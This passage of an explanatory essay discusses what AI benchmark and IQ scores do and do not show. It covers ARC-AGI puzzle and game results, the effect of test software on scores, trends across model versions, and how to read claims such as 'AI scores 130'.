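Scores can differ sharply even between two puzzle tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that develops Chollet's approach to measuring intelligence, publishes a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker into a small interactive game without instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the goal. The percentages on these benchmarks are not IQ scores, because they don't rank the test-taker within a human population.

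In July, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the Anthropic model of that name scored 97.5 percent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 30.16 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. We would not expect a person who is nearly perfect at the puzzles to do so poorly at the games. Models that are better at the puzzles may still tend to be better at the games, but a high score on the first test did not guarantee a high score on the second.

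The gap closed quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation also ran the model with its standard software, and the model scored 62.7 percent. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the lower score to the standard software, which deletes the model's reasoning after every move so that the foundation can compare models from different companies fairly. The set-up that produced the higher score lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves.

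The model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around it. The higher score is better for comparing Astra with people, because they also remember what they have just tried. For ranking Astra against models tested without the extra memory, the lower score is better. With the extra memory, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation nevertheless said the result does not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

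*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the blogger thezvi, reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with retained reasoning and 70.3 percent without it. The run with retained reasoning cost about $4,100, compared with about $24,200 for the run without it.

The same review collects opinions from people who used the model for work. Several who had given it hard math problems were delighted, and one said it had finished a project that had occupied him and another model for two months. But at Every, a company of about 30 people that tries out new models on its own writing, design and programming, nobody who tested it switched to it. The reviewer complains that it solves extremely hard problems but then fails to understand what the user wanted. A blogger selected these anecdotes, so they can't establish how good the model is, but they fit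 the idea that success at well-defined puzzles predicts success at other well-defined problems better than it predicts whether someone will want to work with the model.

### Newer models improve at both

People who take AI IQ scores seriously can point out that models with higher scores are generally more useful. The best score on TrackingAI's unpublished test rose from 116 for o3 to 136 for GPT-5.6 in little more than a year. Over roughly the same period, models got much better at programming and office work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes rising scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for much more than three months. If someone knew only that one model had scored 110 and another 136 on the same unpublished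 test, the second would be the sensible choice.

This is a fair point, and it makes the scores more useful than the sceptics allow, but it concerns differences between models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models with scores of 116, 126 and 136 can complete 40, 50 and 60 percent of the tasks in an office, while employees with the same scores complete 85, 87 and 89 percent. The score predicts performance in both groups, and the same gap in score predicts a larger gap in performance among models. Yet the model with 136 completes fewer tasks than the employee with 116. With other numbers, the model would complete more. We can't tell from the trend across versions which is true of real models and employees, because the trend contains no information about people.

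The trend also does not cover every ability. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total on the checklist more than doubled, but the points for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. Improvement in the other seven abilities therefore did not predict improvement in these three.

A trend over several years is also a poor guide to small differences within one year. Developers now release models with similar scores a few weeks apart, and customers have to choose between them. In April 2026, nine models or versions scored between 132 and 145 on TrackingAI's public test. Results on tasks like the customer's own are more informative for such choices. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra include some results of this kind. For example, Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures don't include GDPval, a benchmark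 of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026).

### How to read "AI scores 130"

In July 2026, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) announced in the headline *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) that GPT-5.6 had passed the "genius line" of 130 and was smarter than 99 percent of people. The article puts the share of people who reach 130 at about 1 percent, but the correct figure is about 2.3 percent. GPT-5.6 scored 136, and about 0.8 percent of people score higher than that.

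A score of 130 means that, on one set of questions, in one form, with one set of instructions and one way of marking, the model got about as many right as a person who scored higher than 98 percent of the norming sample. A careful article names the test and says whether its questions were public, whether the model saw words or pictures, what software it used and how many attempts it had. Readers need these details because the score can depend on them. Claude 4.6 Opus, for example, scored 130 with the questions in words but only 82 with the same questions in pictures.

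If an older model scored 110 and a new one scores higher on the same test under the same conditions, the new one is probably better at other reasoning problems in the same form, and quite possibly at much written work. This inference is stronger when the questions were unpublished and the new model also leads on unrelated benchmarks.

An IQ score of 130 does not show that a model is more capable than 98 percent of people, or that it can do the jobs that people with that score usually do. The model may not even be reliable at things that all of those people find easy. Measuring that reliability takes a different kind of test, such as Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched in November 2026. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) says the exam checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, including after small changes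 to the wording.
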